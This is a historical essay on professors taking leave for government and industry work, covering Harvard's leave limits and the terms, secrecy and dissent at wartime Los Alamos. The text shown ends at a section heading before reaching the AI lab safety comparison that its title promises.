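# Professors on leave to government and industrial research: precedents from Los Alamos to biotechnology, and what they show for AI lab safety work

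## What it means for a professor to work elsewhere on leave

American universities have long let professors take leave to work for a government or a company and then return. During the Second World War, physicists left their departments for Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. Other professors have spent time at Bell Labs, the research arm of AT&T, or managed grants at the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic science. Biologists founded and advised the first biotechnology firms in the 1970s and 1980s. Some professors now lead or oversee safety work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models.

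These professors were often not on leave, or not in the same sense, though people tend to describe them all that way. The difference matters because a professor whose university post is being held can quarrel with an employer at less risk than one who has resigned.

### The arrangements

| Arrangement | Who employs the professor | Who pays | Right to return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave of absence | The host, while the university keeps the post open | Usually the host | Yes, until the leave runs out |
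| Sabbatical | The university | The university, at full or half salary | Yes, sometimes with a duty to return |
| Assignment (loan) | The university | The university, which the host repays | Yes; the professor never leaves the payroll |
| Consultancy | The university | The university pays the salary, the client a fee | Not needed |
| Split appointment | Both at once | Each for its own share | Not needed for the university share |
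| Resignation with later rehiring | The new employer only | The new employer | None |

A leave of absence is a period, usually unpaid and limited in time, in which a professor works elsewhere and keeps the university post. "Unpaid" means that the university pays no salary, though the host normally does. The right to return entitles the professor to resume the post when the leave ends. Harvard Medical School's *Leaves of Absence* guarantees the position to anyone who comes back in time. Harvard's school of public health tells its faculty that by requesting leave instead of resigning, they signal "a good-faith intention to return" (Harvard Chan School, 2023).

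Even within Harvard, schools differ on how much of the university job a professor keeps doing while on leave. The Chan School bars a professor on leave from leading a course, chairing a dissertation committee or acting as principal investigator (the scientist responsible) on a Harvard grant. The Faculty of Arts and Sciences expects people on unpaid research leave to keep advising their students, according to its *Research Leaves of Absence*. So a physicist on leave at a company may still meet doctoral students every week while bound to keep the company's secrets.

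A sabbatical is a paid leave that a professor earns by teaching. In the Faculty of Arts and Sciences, a professor ordinarily earns one semester at full salary after six semesters in residence, and can stretch it to a year at half salary. The university remains the employer and still limits outside work. Someone on half salary should have a half-time contract elsewhere, not a full-time one. Some schools also require professors to return afterward. Under the Harvard Graduate School of Design's *Policies Regarding Faculty Leaves and Short-Term Absences* (2021), a professor must return for at least a full year after a sabbatical or refund the salary.

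A professor on assignment, or loan, works for a host while the home university remains the employer and the host repays the salary. *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), in the Code of Federal Regulations, implements a 1970 law that lets US agencies and universities exchange staff in this way. NSF uses the law to borrow some of its rotators, the outside scientists who serve there temporarily. According to the U.S. Department of Labor, an assignment can last up to two years, and the agency head can extend it by up to two more if the other parties agree. Federal conflict-of-interest law covers the borrowed professor. In *Assignment of a Non-federal Employee to a Federal Agency*, the government tells agencies not to offer permanent jobs to people on loan or use assignments to help anyone change careers.

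A consultant gives paid, part-time advice to an outside body while keeping a full university post, so nobody needs to promise a return. Universities limit the hours. Harvard University's *Statement on Outside Activities of Holders of Academic Appointments* (2000) caps outside work at 20 percent of a professor's total professional effort and allows each faculty to convert that into its own measure, such as 40 days a year.

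Split appointments are harder to police because the professor holds a university post and an outside post at the same time. Michigan State University has separate rules for these appointments and for sabbaticals (*Dual Appointments Policy Frequently Asked Questions*, 2019).

Finally, a professor can resign, as the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert did to run the biotechnology firm Biogen. A professor who resigns can return only if the university chooses to rehire them, perhaps years later and with different people voting.

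### Harvard's two-year limit

Harvard has the best-known limit on leaves, set by its governing board, the Harvard Corporation. The Medical School cites a policy that the Corporation reaffirmed on October 6, 1975, which allows one year of leave, renewable for one more. Professors who have not returned after two years lose their appointments automatically, even if they have tenure. Some schools are stricter. The Faculty of Arts and Sciences' *General Leave Policies* allow a second unpaid year only "on occasion", for service in the public interest, and the design school allows one only in unusual circumstances such as national service. On the face of these rules, a physicist in Arts and Sciences who joins a company gets one year, while a colleague at the Medical School may get two.

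Universities limit leave mostly for internal reasons. Somebody has to teach the courses, and an empty chair blocks another scholar's career. Harvard's government department gave these reasons in the case of Henry Kissinger, who left in 1969 to advise President Nixon on national security. Kissinger resigned his professorship in January 1971, three days before his leave expired. Epps reported in *Kissinger Formally Resigns Harvard Post*, in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, that the department had voted to hold the chair vacant for at least a year and to recommend his reappointment at any time in the next 20 months. The department stopped waiting for him at the end of Nixon's first term. Its chairman, James Q. Wilson, told the Crimson that it had teaching needs to meet and other qualified candidates to consider.

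Other universities give similar reasons but leave more to discretion. The University of California renews leaves in steps of a year or less, "but not indefinitely", after weighing the effect on a department's teaching, research and service. The University of Delaware's *Academic Leave of Absence for One or More Semesters* denies unpaid leave for temporary jobs that offer "no real intellectual advancement", a criterion based on the type of work rather than the length of the leave.

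Harvard's limit on leave was once softer than it is now. Epps (1970) reported that a professor who wanted more than two years could ask the university's president for permission. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, President Kennedy's ambassador to India, had obtained six extra months this way because of a border flare-up between India and China. In 2010, however, Harvard officials and professors told The Harvard Crimson that the university had never granted an extension and that Galbraith had hurried home to save his tenure. Epps's account is probably the better one because it was written some forty years closer to the events.

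Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Harvard professor of government, had taken leave to work for Nixon in 1969 and again in 1973. In 1975 the dean of the faculty granted him what *Faculty In the Real World*, an article in The Harvard Crimson, called "an unprecedented third leave" to become ambassador to the United Nations. The Corporation reaffirmed the two-year limit on leave that October. The timing suggests that Moynihan's case prompted the decision, but does not prove it. Harvard's president, Derek Bok, had already insisted on the limit that year in the case of another professor, the incoming labor secretary John Dunlop. "After two years you have to give up your right to come back," he told the *Crimson*.

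Moynihan reached the limit on his leave within months. On the last day, he wrote to President Ford about Harvard, "I must return now, or must give up for good my professorship there" (Moynihan, 1976). He left the United Nations and went back to Harvard. That autumn he won a seat in the Senate, and in December he gave up the professorship, The Harvard Crimson reported in *Moynihan Resigns* (1976).

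Lawrence Summers met the same limit in 2010, when he was President Obama's chief economic adviser. When he announced that he was leaving, the White House cited Harvard's limit on leave. Critics wondered whether he was really leaving because he was unhappy with the administration, and outsiders had no way to tell. A fixed limit lets a professor leave a post without a public quarrel, but it also hides any disagreement behind the departure.

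Summers resigned his Harvard post in 1993, rather than take leave, to join the Clinton administration. Harvard reappointed him to the economics department in 2001, when he returned as the university's president. Edwin Reischauer, Kennedy's ambassador to Japan, had also resigned from Harvard and returned, but to a special university-wide professorship because the history department had filled his old chair. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology turned down Walt Rostow, Kissinger's predecessor at the White House, when he asked for his economics post back. Kissinger reportedly feared that antiwar colleagues would slight him if he returned. After a professor resigns, the chance of returning depends partly on what former colleagues think of the work done in the meantime.

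### Loyalty, and the two kinds of conflict

The Corporation's limit sets how long a professor's leave can last, but not who has to take one. This hardly mattered for Americans in Washington, because the US government made them go on leave anyway. It did matter for Sugata Bose, a Harvard historian who won a seat in the Indian parliament in 2014 and kept teaching. D'Arms (2018) reports in *New FAS Policy Restricts Professors' Ability to Hold Public Service Positions* that the dean of the Faculty of Arts and Sciences then approved a new policy in May 2017. Under it, professors must take unpaid leave, for two years at most, if public service takes more than 20 percent of their professional effort or has "undue potential" to do so. The policy also rules out service that could draw a professor's "primary professional loyalty" away from Harvard.

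Daniel Smail, who chaired the history department, objected to the policy. His colleague Nancy Cott had served as a consultant and expert witness for the lawyers who challenged the Defense of Marriage Act, the federal law against recognising same-sex marriages, and the work had probably taken more than a fifth of her time. Smail thought that for-profit consulting deserved limits, but that loyalty to the public good could never conflict with loyalty to a university, since universities exist to serve the public. Jeremy Stein, the economist who chaired the committee behind the policy, answered that some jobs take few hours but still pull a person away from students and research whenever their duties conflict. Stein seems right about this, since a member of parliament, for example, cannot skip a confidence vote for a seminar. But Smail was worried about how a dean would use so broad a standard,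 and Stein's answer does not resolve that.

Stein was describing a conflict of commitment, in which outside work takes time or loyalty owed to the university. A professor who runs a company's research division and keeps cancelling meetings with doctoral students has this conflict. According to Engelmayer's *Conflicts of Interest* (1981), Harvard's Faculty Council included the idea in the guidelines it proposed in 1981 and singled out professors who served as executive officers of companies. Even worthwhile work can create this conflict, and the Harvard Gazette describes such outside activities as "often valuable in themselves".

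A conflict of interest arises when a private stake could sway a decision made on behalf of others. A professor who owns shares in a drug company and runs a trial of its drug has one, even if the trial takes only an hour a week. Harvard requires professors to disclose such stakes and may permit them on conditions.

Leave largely solves the conflict of commitment, because the professor no longer owes the university a full working week, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest that comes from owning company stock. A professor who returns with stock in a company and then sits on a committee choosing between that company and a rival needs to recuse themselves from the decision. Harvard's arts and sciences faculty therefore keeps its conflict policies in force during leaves, and the Medical School directs anyone taking leave to work for a for-profit employer to its research integrity office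 or the equivalent office at an affiliated hospital.

### What to compare, and on what evidence

Three questions apply to every professor who works elsewhere. Did the professor stay independent, meaning free to refuse work, dissent, publish and leave without losing their livelihood or standing? What knowledge came back to the university, whether as publications, skills, materials, people or research questions? And how did those involved handle divided loyalty?

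The usual baseline for independence is the American Association of University Professors' *1940 Statement of Principles*, which claims for teachers "full freedom in research and in the publication of the results". It makes paid research subject to an understanding with the university. Universities most often justify leave by the hope that professors will bring knowledge back. Carnegie Mellon's *Public Service Leaves* encourages public service partly because it could make professors more competent when they return.

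Good intentions are easy to announce, so it helps to look at six terms of a professor's leave: who pays the professor, who can dismiss them, who owns the results, who approves publications, who must recuse themselves from which decisions, and what guarantees the professor's return.

The organization that pays a professor can usually dismiss them too, but not always. A company can fire a professor on leave from the company job but not from the university post. A host can send back a professor on loan, but the university keeps paying the salary. Someone who has resigned from the university has neither protection. Much of a professor's independence from the host therefore comes from the guarantee of return, which weakens as the deadline approaches. A professor who is twenty months into a two-year leave and wants to stay has begun to depend on the host.

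Ownership and publication clearance determine which work a professor can bring back from leave. Harvard's statement of 2000 deals with "use, not ownership" and leaves ownership to a separate policy on inventions, patents and copyrights. The host will normally have its own contract for the professor to sign. The Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences lets professors consult only if the arrangement "in no way inhibits publication" of results obtained within the university. This rule does not cover results obtained at the company, which may decide what the professor can publish from that work. Recusal needs a list of specific decisions to be effective, because a general promise to avoid conflicts leaves the professor to judge each case alone, usually under time pressure.

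No one kind of evidence on this is good enough alone. Wartime contracts and letters give exact terms, but war narrowed people's choices so much that the terms may not carry over to peacetime. Memoirs and oral histories can describe what it was like to refuse an order or withhold a result, but they come mostly from people who did well, and decades later, when memory slips, as it seems to have done over Galbraith's leave. Auditors count money and check rules but can leave the benefits unmeasured. GAO (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that NSF had not fully evaluated the results of its rotator programs. Case histories follow a conflict step by step, but historians choose cases that are famous or went wrong. Surveys reach ordinary scientists, who may understate their own secrecy. Career data, the publication and job records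 of many people over years, avoid that problem but are subject to selection effects, which are differences between groups that come from who joined them rather than what happened there. If the professors whom companies recruit were already the most productive, their later output tells us little about the leave. Recent reports on AI companies are closest to the present case, but they depend on what the companies and professors choose to disclose, and they are too new to show what happens after the professors return.

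## Wartime records: the terms on which professors went to Los Alamos

In November 1942 the US Army chose a boys' boarding school on a remote mesa as the site of the Los Alamos laboratory. J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist at the University of California and the laboratory's scientific director, then had to recruit its staff. Most of the physicists he wanted had already left their departments for other war work. Robert Bacher, for instance, was a Cornell professor on leave at the Radiation Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which was developing radar.

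*Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, 1961) gives the fullest account of the terms on which professors went to Los Alamos. David Hawkins wrote this official history just after the war, and the laboratory released it fifteen years later with some deletions for security. He had handled security and draft deferments at Los Alamos, so he was partly describing his own work.

### Recruitment in early 1943

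Oppenheimer could not tell candidates what the laboratory was for, where it was or how long the work would last, according to *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost* (Seidel, 1993), an article for the laboratory's fiftieth anniversary. According to *Living at Los Alamos*, a popular history of the laboratory, recruiters could tell scientists something about the nature of the work, but technicians and administrators had to accept an unknown job in an unknown place. Scientists could not tell their wives where they were going or why.

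Most candidates were working for universities under contract to the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the civilian agency that ran much of American war research. The government paid for the research, and the universities employed the scientists. The scientists could work on weapons for years as civilians, so they saw no reason to join the Army.

Hiring professors also meant taking them from their colleagues. At Princeton, Robert Wilson's group had lost its project on separating uranium isotopes and become, in his words, "a research team without a problem". The whole group signed up for Los Alamos, but nobody told Henry Smyth, the professor in charge of it. Smyth complained to James Conant, who was both president of Harvard and head of the National Defense Research Committee, a part of OSRD. After that, Conant asked the department head or laboratory director before Oppenheimer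 approached any of their scientists. If a scientist hesitated, Conant or General Leslie Groves, the Army officer in charge of the bomb project, wrote to him about the importance of the sacrifice.

These letters often failed. Oppenheimer set out to recruit 33 physicists, and 15 came. Ernest Lawrence, who directed the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, would not release Franz Kurie. John Van Vleck stayed at Harvard even though Conant was its president. At this stage, an established physicist could refuse a secret and urgent job at Los Alamos and continue with other war work.

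Pay was not an incentive either. Hawkins describes a "no loss no gain" rule for many of the scientists. Because universities normally paid professors for ten months, the laboratory paid them twelve-tenths of their old salary for a full year, so a professor who had earned $4,000 would get $4,800. Recruits from industry kept their higher salaries, which caused some resentment. Professors had no shares or bonus to lose by leaving.

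### The dispute over uniforms

Groves wanted a military laboratory whose scientists would serve as officers, and Oppenheimer at first agreed. On January 30, 1943, Oppenheimer met at the Biltmore Hotel in New York to discuss recruiting with Bacher; Isidor Rabi, a Columbia professor and deputy director of the MIT laboratory; and Edwin McMillan and Luis Alvarez of the University of California. Bacher asked who would have final authority over the new laboratory. He recalled that it took some time to get an answer out of Oppenheimer, and that when they learned scientists would take Army commissions, "we were horrified."

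Oppenheimer passed their objections on to Conant. The scientists expected military control to cause friction and damage morale. They were more worried that an order from a military superior would bind the whole laboratory, which would then "in effect lose its scientific autonomy". A wartime officer cannot resign over a disagreement, so a professor in uniform might have kept his chair at Cornell but lost the freedom to return to it.

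Groves's reason was that the later stages of the work would involve explosives and dangerous materials, which he thought called for special security. But Oppenheimer warned Conant that the physicists would stick together. If the Army insisted, he said, the MIT men would refuse, and others who had already planned to come would reconsider.

The *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* of February 25, 1943 (Groves and Conant, 1943) set out the compromise, which divided the work into two periods. During the research period, the laboratory would be strictly civilian, on much the same terms as an OSRD contract. When large-scale work on the weapon began, no earlier than January 1, 1944, commissioned officers would make up the scientific staff, but nobody hired as a civilian would have to accept a commission. Groves and Conant allowed Oppenheimer to show the letter to people he was trying to recruit,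 so he finally had written terms to offer.

When Bacher accepted his post, he also submitted his resignation, to take effect when the laboratory became military. The historian Martin Sherwin later quoted him as saying that he would walk out on the day he had to put on a uniform. In an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, Bacher corrected him, saying he had written that he resigned "on the day it became a military project". The difference matters because a threat to walk out leaves room for second thoughts and persuasion, whereas Bacher had already resigned, on a condition that only the Army could bring about.

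Accounts differ on when Bacher agreed to come. According to Seidel, Oppenheimer told Conant in January 1943 that only Bacher had accepted so far. Caltech's *The Manhattan Project* says that Bacher refused at first, because his role was unclear and he doubted that a bomb deserved resources that could go to radar. In that account, Oppenheimer was on April 28 still urging him to take charge of experimental physics. Perhaps Bacher agreed in principle and then hesitated over the actual job.

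Rabi stayed at MIT and advised Los Alamos as a consultant, which kept him out of any chain of command there. Hans Bethe, Bacher's colleague at Cornell, had also found the military too inflexible when he worked with it on radar, but he joined the laboratory and headed its Theoretical Division.

The second period never began. Hawkins writes that the difficulties expected of a civilian laboratory did not appear, so the Army dropped its plan. Bacher gave Groves some credit for this because he thought Groves, as a good manager, had simply postponed the question.

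The concession that the professors won did not extend to many of the younger people working beside them, who served in uniform. In February 1944 the War Department stopped deferring men under 22 who worked for its contractors. The Army drafted the laboratory's young scientists and sent them back to the same laboratory as enlisted men in its Special Engineer Detachment. Other soldiers with technical training joined them, and by May 1945, 29 percent of the detachment had college degrees, including a few doctorates. The laboratory's travel restrictions were harder on these soldiers than on the civilians, whose families lived on the site, because a soldier could not bring his wife even to nearby Santa Fe.

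### What the University of California's contract protected

The University of California was the laboratory's contractor, first under a letter of intent from OSRD that took effect on January 1, 1943, and from April 20 under a formal contract with the Army. A physicist on leave from Cornell or Princeton was therefore on the University of California's payroll, and after six months he had to pay into the pension system for California state employees.

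Pelfrey writes in *History's Coils* (2018) that the university's president, Robert Sproul, and its governing board, the Regents, agreed to the contract as a temporary act of war service without learning much about its purpose. Sproul once guessed in public that the purpose might be "a death ray". Hawkins writes that the university had almost no say in policy at Los Alamos, and that security rules kept its officers out of discussions about how the laboratory worked.

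Even so, the contract kept the scientists civilians, and the university insisted that its own staff do the purchasing. Groves and Conant had made Oppenheimer responsible for security inside the laboratory, so officers could not decide who could talk to whom. Scientists also kept roughly academic hours. The Army wanted supervisors to certify attendance by the half-day, but the laboratory refused, and each scientist reported his own absences once a month.

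An Army contracting officer in Los Angeles could veto salary decisions. The laboratory proposed a pay scale in June 1943 but did not get approval until February 1944, and until then it could not run a system of promotions. The university could also do little about the risks of the work. Security rules prevented scientists from taking out new life insurance, and radiation injuries might not show for ten or fifteen years. The government eventually deposited $1 million with the university to pay up to $10,000 for injuries caused by hazards on a secret list.

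The contract protected personal freedom even less. For about a year and a half, staff could not travel beyond the local area or have contact with outside acquaintances, except on laboratory business or in a personal emergency. *Living at Los Alamos* gives the travel limit as 100 miles and says staff had to report even a chance meeting with a friend. The laboratory lifted these restrictions in the autumn of 1944.

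In 1943 Oppenheimer heard rumors that someone was secretly opening letters, and he protested to Groves's office. Groves investigated and found nothing. Many of the laboratory's staff then asked for official censorship, perhaps because they preferred a known censor to a suspected one, and the Army began reading the mail that December. Hawkins found this amusing, but it shows how much the staff's expectations had already changed.

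Oppenheimer also faced restrictions. Groves (1943), in a letter published as *Oppenheimer's Travel Guidance*, asked him not to fly, not to drive more than a few miles, and to take a guard when he drove about town. This was a request, not an order, but Groves had executive authority over the whole project.

Staff at Los Alamos could not publish openly. They wrote up their results in reports that circulated inside the laboratory, and what they could publish or teach after they left in 1945 and 1946 depended on postwar secrecy rules. In its 1940 statement, the American Association of University Professors had claimed full freedom to publish for professors, but those who went to Los Alamos gave that up without knowing for how long.

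### Compartmentalization inside and outside the fence

Compartmentalization is the rule that people may know only what they need for their own tasks. It limits what a spy or a careless talker can reveal, and armies normally protect secrets this way. It also prevents a chemist from learning that a physicist nearby has already solved his problem.

Many of the scientists had worked under compartmentalization in other war laboratories and firmly opposed it. It was a bigger problem for work on the bomb, because nobody could foresee all the difficulties and the design had to be ready by the time the factories had produced enough uranium or plutonium. Oppenheimer (1943) complained to Enrico Fermi in *Oppenheimer's Invitation to Fermi* that information had been "so highly compartmentalized" that the project needed a long conference to catch up.

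Groves and the scientists agreed that staff could talk freely inside the laboratory in return for unusually strict limits on contact with everyone outside it, including travel bans and censorship. The scientists' demand for open discussion thus strengthened the Army's case for an isolated site. Hawkins makes open discussion look more like a trade, while *Living at Los Alamos* describes it as a victory for Oppenheimer over the military. Hawkins's version fits better with what the scientists gave up.

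At Los Alamos, only "staff members", meaning people with a scientific degree or equivalent training, could attend the weekly colloquium. Regular attendance gave them a fairly complete picture of the bomb, though speakers left out some tactical details and sometimes the exact numbers. The Army officers who ran the town mostly did not know what the laboratory was doing.

Information remained compartmentalized between Los Alamos and the other sites. In June 1943 Groves's side allowed named representatives to exchange certain chemical and nuclear data with the Metallurgical Laboratory, the project's laboratory at the University of Chicago, but they could not discuss weapon design or the operation of reactors. Early estimates of when the factory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, would deliver uranium were so vague and contradictory that Los Alamos's governing board said it could not make a schedule. Oppenheimer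 did not get permission to visit Oak Ridge until November 1943.

Edward Condon, who came from the electrical company Westinghouse to be Oppenheimer's deputy, thought the laboratory had accepted too much secrecy. He left after a few weeks, in May 1943. Seidel says he resigned because he disagreed with Groves's policy of compartmentalization. Hawkins, in the official history, writes only that Condon had not "fully determined to remain". Both may be true, but a reader of the official history alone would not learn that the laboratory's second-in-command had resigned over this disagreement.

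### Rotblat, the Franck Report and Szilard's petition

The uniform dispute was about working conditions, and Condon's was about secrecy. By late 1944 a few scientists had begun to ask whether they should build the bomb at all, or how the government should use it.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist from the University of Liverpool, was one of the scientists Britain sent to Los Alamos from December 1943 onward. He joined because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. When he learned late in 1944 that the Germans had given up their effort, he asked to leave and returned to Liverpool. He is usually described as the only scientist to quit the project on grounds of conscience. In a 1985 essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he recalled that security officers had a file accusing him of spying and that he agreed to hide his real reasons from his colleagues. He told them he was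 worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. He was writing forty years later, and few other people could have confirmed his account. If it is accurate, he was free to leave as long as he kept his reasons quiet.

The scientists in Chicago spoke up more openly. James Franck, a Nobel Prize winner who had left Germany after the Nazis came to power, held a chair at the University of Chicago. AIP's *The Manhattan Project and predecessor organizations* lists him as director of the Metallurgical Laboratory's chemistry division, later as associate director of the project and finally as a consultant. Like Bacher, Franck set his conditions before he started work. He obtained a promise that if the United States got the bomb first, he could put his views on its use to someone at the highest level.

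In June 1945 a committee of seven chaired by Franck argued that a surprise attack on Japan would cost the United States the trust it needed to prevent a nuclear arms race. It proposed first demonstrating the bomb to observers from other countries, in a desert or on a barren island. Franck took the report to Washington himself. A few days later a panel of four scientists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, told the government it could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. Franck had more or less got his hearing, but he did not change the decision.

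Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had helped persuade President Roosevelt to take up uranium research, was a member of Franck's committee. He had been quarrelling with the project's managers for years. In *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (1944), his notes for a meeting with Vannevar Bush, the head of OSRD, he complained that administrators had "crippled from the start" the scientists' work. In July 1945 he wrote a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard and 69 others at the Chicago laboratory signed it. The petition went through official channels, and Truman probably never saw it.

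Szilard sent copies of the petition to Los Alamos. Edward Teller, who was working there on an early idea for a hydrogen bomb, declined to sign, replying that no protest could clear his conscience. He later said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of it. Oppenheimer, who as director had fought for open discussion of physics, did not let the petition circulate, on the grounds that scientists had no special standing to decide how the government used the weapon. Wilson did, however, recall organizing a meeting at Los Alamos about what the bomb would do to civilization.

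### Whether a post to return to made dissent easier

A post elsewhere clearly made it easier to leave or to refuse to come. Bacher could resign in advance because Cornell had only lent him to MIT. Rotblat had a post at Liverpool. The physicist who ran the laboratory's personnel office for its first year, a department chairman at Washington University in St. Louis, went back to his old position in 1944, and Hawkins records no quarrel over it. But the post did not have to be at a university. Condon had come from a company, and Felix Bloch, a Stanford professor, left Los Alamos to work on radar at another war laboratory. In 1943 a physicist with Bacher's skills could find essential work almost anywhere, and this probably improved his bargaining position as much as tenure did.

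The link between a secure post and protest over the use of the bomb is much weaker. Szilard, the most persistent critic, had no professorship to return to. Many senior physicists at Los Alamos had one, and they kept working. Since they had the same protection as Rotblat, that protection cannot explain his decision to leave.

Franck, Szilard and Rotblat were all Europeans who had feared a German bomb, and they lost their main reason for building one when Germany fell behind. That does not seem enough to explain why they acted differently from their colleagues, since Bethe and Teller were also refugees from Europe and stayed until the work was finished.

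Los Alamos and the Chicago laboratory both drew on professors with similar guarantees, yet the organized protest came from Chicago. By mid-1945 the Chicago laboratory had done most of its share of the work, and its scientists had time to think about what would follow. Los Alamos was preparing the first test explosion, which took place on July 16, the day before the date on the final version of Szilard's petition. Oppenheimer discouraged signatures, while Farrington Daniels, the Chicago laboratory's director, polled his staff on how to use the bomb. The largest group, 46 percent of the 150 who answered, favored a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender. Workload and leadership seem to explain more of the difference than the professors' right to return, although this compares only two laboratories.

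The lack of recorded disagreement is also weak evidence that people agreed. The Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's own history of the town, *Manhattan District History* (1973), acknowledges that staff settled many matters orally to preserve secrecy and sometimes destroyed documents. Hawkins warned that his official record left out "subjective factors", including clashes of opinion, though he did not think this seriously distorted the picture. Some later accounts agree because one is based on another. The Nuclear Museum's *University Partners* (2014), for example, adapts Seidel's article, so the two count as one source for the recruitment story.

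The recollections of Bacher, Wilson and Teller come from men who ran divisions or groups. A young physicist who objected in 1944 had much less bargaining power. If he left, he risked losing his deferment and being drafted, and he was unlikely to be interviewed about it decades later. He was also more typical of the Los Alamos staff. According to Hawkins, the average age of the scientific and technical staff was under thirty, which left most of them exposed to the draft.

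## Wartime records: what scientists could take home from Los Alamos

When Japan surrendered in August 1945, the Los Alamos laboratory had finished the job it was built for and had no new one. Neither the government nor the University of California had planned for its future, according to *After Trinity*, a chapter in a popular history of the laboratory. Congress had not yet passed a law on atomic energy. In 1946 Robert Sproul, the university's president, hoped to be rid of "bomb making, plutonium, and New Mexico", Pelfrey writes, but the next year he reluctantly extended the contract for five years.

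The main record of these months is the sequel to Hawkins's official history, which Edith Truslow and Ralph Carlisle Smith finished in October 1947. Smith also ran the division that handled the laboratory's secret documents, so he knew firsthand the rules on taking knowledge home.

### Who left, and who could not decide

Truslow and Smith divided the Los Alamos staff of September 1945 into five groups and listed academics on leave from universities first. The other groups were young PhDs, graduate students, technicians and office workers, and soldiers and sailors.

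The academics on leave had posts waiting, but most could not return at once because the war had ended just as the academic year began. Meanwhile, other universities made them offers, because departments had lost much of their technical staff and the bomb had given physicists an extraordinary reputation. Companies made offers too, and Truslow and Smith concede that the higher salaries tempted people to "shop around". A professor whose old post was still open could do so at little risk.

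The younger scientists had a harder choice. The new PhDs had spent almost their whole careers in government laboratories and were used to the pace and the technical help. Many graduate students had interrupted their studies one to three years after a bachelor's degree. They now had families to support and knew one narrow specialty well, and they expected going back to classes to be hard.

The staff also disagreed about what the laboratory was for. One group, led by a senior scientist whom Truslow and Smith do not name, wanted to abandon the site and leave it as a monument. Others wanted to keep it for peaceful research, and others thought the country needed it to keep making weapons. Norris Bradbury, who took over from Oppenheimer as director on October 17, 1945, belonged to the last group. He was a Stanford physics professor who had come to Los Alamos as a naval officer.

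On October 1 Bradbury had told the senior staff that patriotism would no longer keep people at Los Alamos. He said the rule that nobody should gain or lose by war work had to end, since the project was now "just another employer". He promised to put staff in touch with outside employers. If someone got an outside offer, the project might make at most one counter-offer, and it would let the person go if it couldn't match the offer. He would urge people without degrees to leave and get them, and then try to win the good ones back. He also hoped that scientists could one day trade places with university colleagues for a year at a time. He said that for the moment, many people would rather not learn secrets they couldn't use in a university.

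Bradbury put the technical staff at about 3,000 and expected to have housing for some 1,100 within three to six months. *After Trinity* puts the staff at close to 1,000 by October 1945, which is hard to reconcile with his figure. Bradbury gave his figure at the time, and he still counted over a thousand staff in July 1946, so the decline probably took months. All eight leaders of the wartime technical divisions, including Bethe, Fermi and Bacher, left between November 1945 and February 1946.

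Others stayed on without committing themselves. The laboratory had always paid the fare home for anyone who resigned, a minor term of wartime employment that made leaving cheaper. In May 1946 it announced that it would stop paying in September, with a few exceptions. The undecided then made up their minds, as the managers had intended.

### Los Alamos University

In September 1945 the laboratory started a lecture program, jokingly called Los Alamos University, for soldiers and junior civilians who wanted to finish their degrees. The senior scientists taught while they waited to leave. Fermi taught neutron physics, Bethe electromagnetic theory and Teller quantum mechanics. Rudolf Peierls, one of the British scientists, taught hydrodynamics from a laboratory report instead of a textbook.

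Most of this was physics and chemistry that the lecturers could have taught at home. There was no course on microwaves, the basis of wartime radar, because some of the material was still confidential. Fermi's outline did include chain reactions, perhaps because his audience worked inside the secure site.

Truslow and Smith's table lists 279 enrolments for credit and 399 by auditors across 18 courses. Fewer than half of the enrolments for credit, 134, earned it. Their text describes these totals as about 678 men taking part and 134 earning college credit, but the figures count enrolments, so a soldier who took three courses appears three times. Differential equations led to the most credits, 22 from 28 enrolments, while hydrodynamics led to three from ten.

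The university soon faded. Classes met during working hours and interfered with the laboratory's work, and Bradbury wanted them moved to free time. McClenahan's *Los Alamos University Provided Top-Notch Technical Education* collects participants' memories. The physicist Raemer Schreiber recalled that the university "sort of dribbled out" because the audience kept changing. Haskell Sheinberg, a former student, said that most of the professors wanted to return to their own universities. He thought the school had lasted a year or more, but the enrolment table covers only October 1945 to June 1946. Another student, Paul Numerof, repeated a rumor that Harvard had agreed to recognize the courses if Los Alamos would recognize Harvard's, though he did not know whether it was true.

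### Secret theses

In July 1946 the laboratory invited 24 representatives of universities, nearly all in the western half of the country, to discuss training their doctoral students. Bradbury's staff proposed to take 15 to 25 students at a time, after two years of graduate study, and employ them for about a year while they did their thesis research.

The attraction was equipment and technique. John Manley, who had been running the physics division, described an instrument that sorted electrical pulses by size into ten channels at once, making some measurements about ten times faster. Bradbury said that such devices could be released, but that publishing them took time and that a student could carry the skill home sooner. J. Rud Nielsen of the University of Oklahoma, where nobody had yet done nuclear physics, saw a chance to build up the field faster than his university could alone.

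Los Alamos kept some of the machines it had borrowed. The laboratory was now arranging to buy Harvard's cyclotron, and it bought two other particle accelerators it had on loan. It failed to get a third from the University of Wisconsin and had to build its own.

The obvious difficulty was that a student's university could not read a classified thesis. Bradbury had already handled several such theses by appointing a committee of people with security clearance, including someone from the student's university if possible. The committee read the thesis and reported to him, and he told the university the thesis's general subject and the committee's verdict. The project printed the thesis as an internal report, which could not leave the project until the authorities declassified it. Bradbury said five or ten theses had passed this way, and he expected that half to three-quarters of future student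 work could be declassified.

M. A. Stewart, a graduate dean at the University of California, accepted the merits of the plan but worried about the precedent. He feared that a university that gave degrees for work it could not supervise might end up granting something closer to an honorary degree. His own university required two copies of every thesis in its library. He had allowed exceptions for students whose studies the war had interrupted, but only where a faculty member had been on site. He thought his council would be stricter in future. Nielsen considered these fears mostly imaginary. For secret work, Stewart's objection seems stronger than Nielsen's reply, because a university discovers its own committee's mistakes through outside readers.

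Stewart also warned that university administrators were "a little bit tired" of requests for leave. Enrolments in physics and chemistry were rising fast, and departments needed their professors back in the classroom.

### Declassified papers and the Smyth Report

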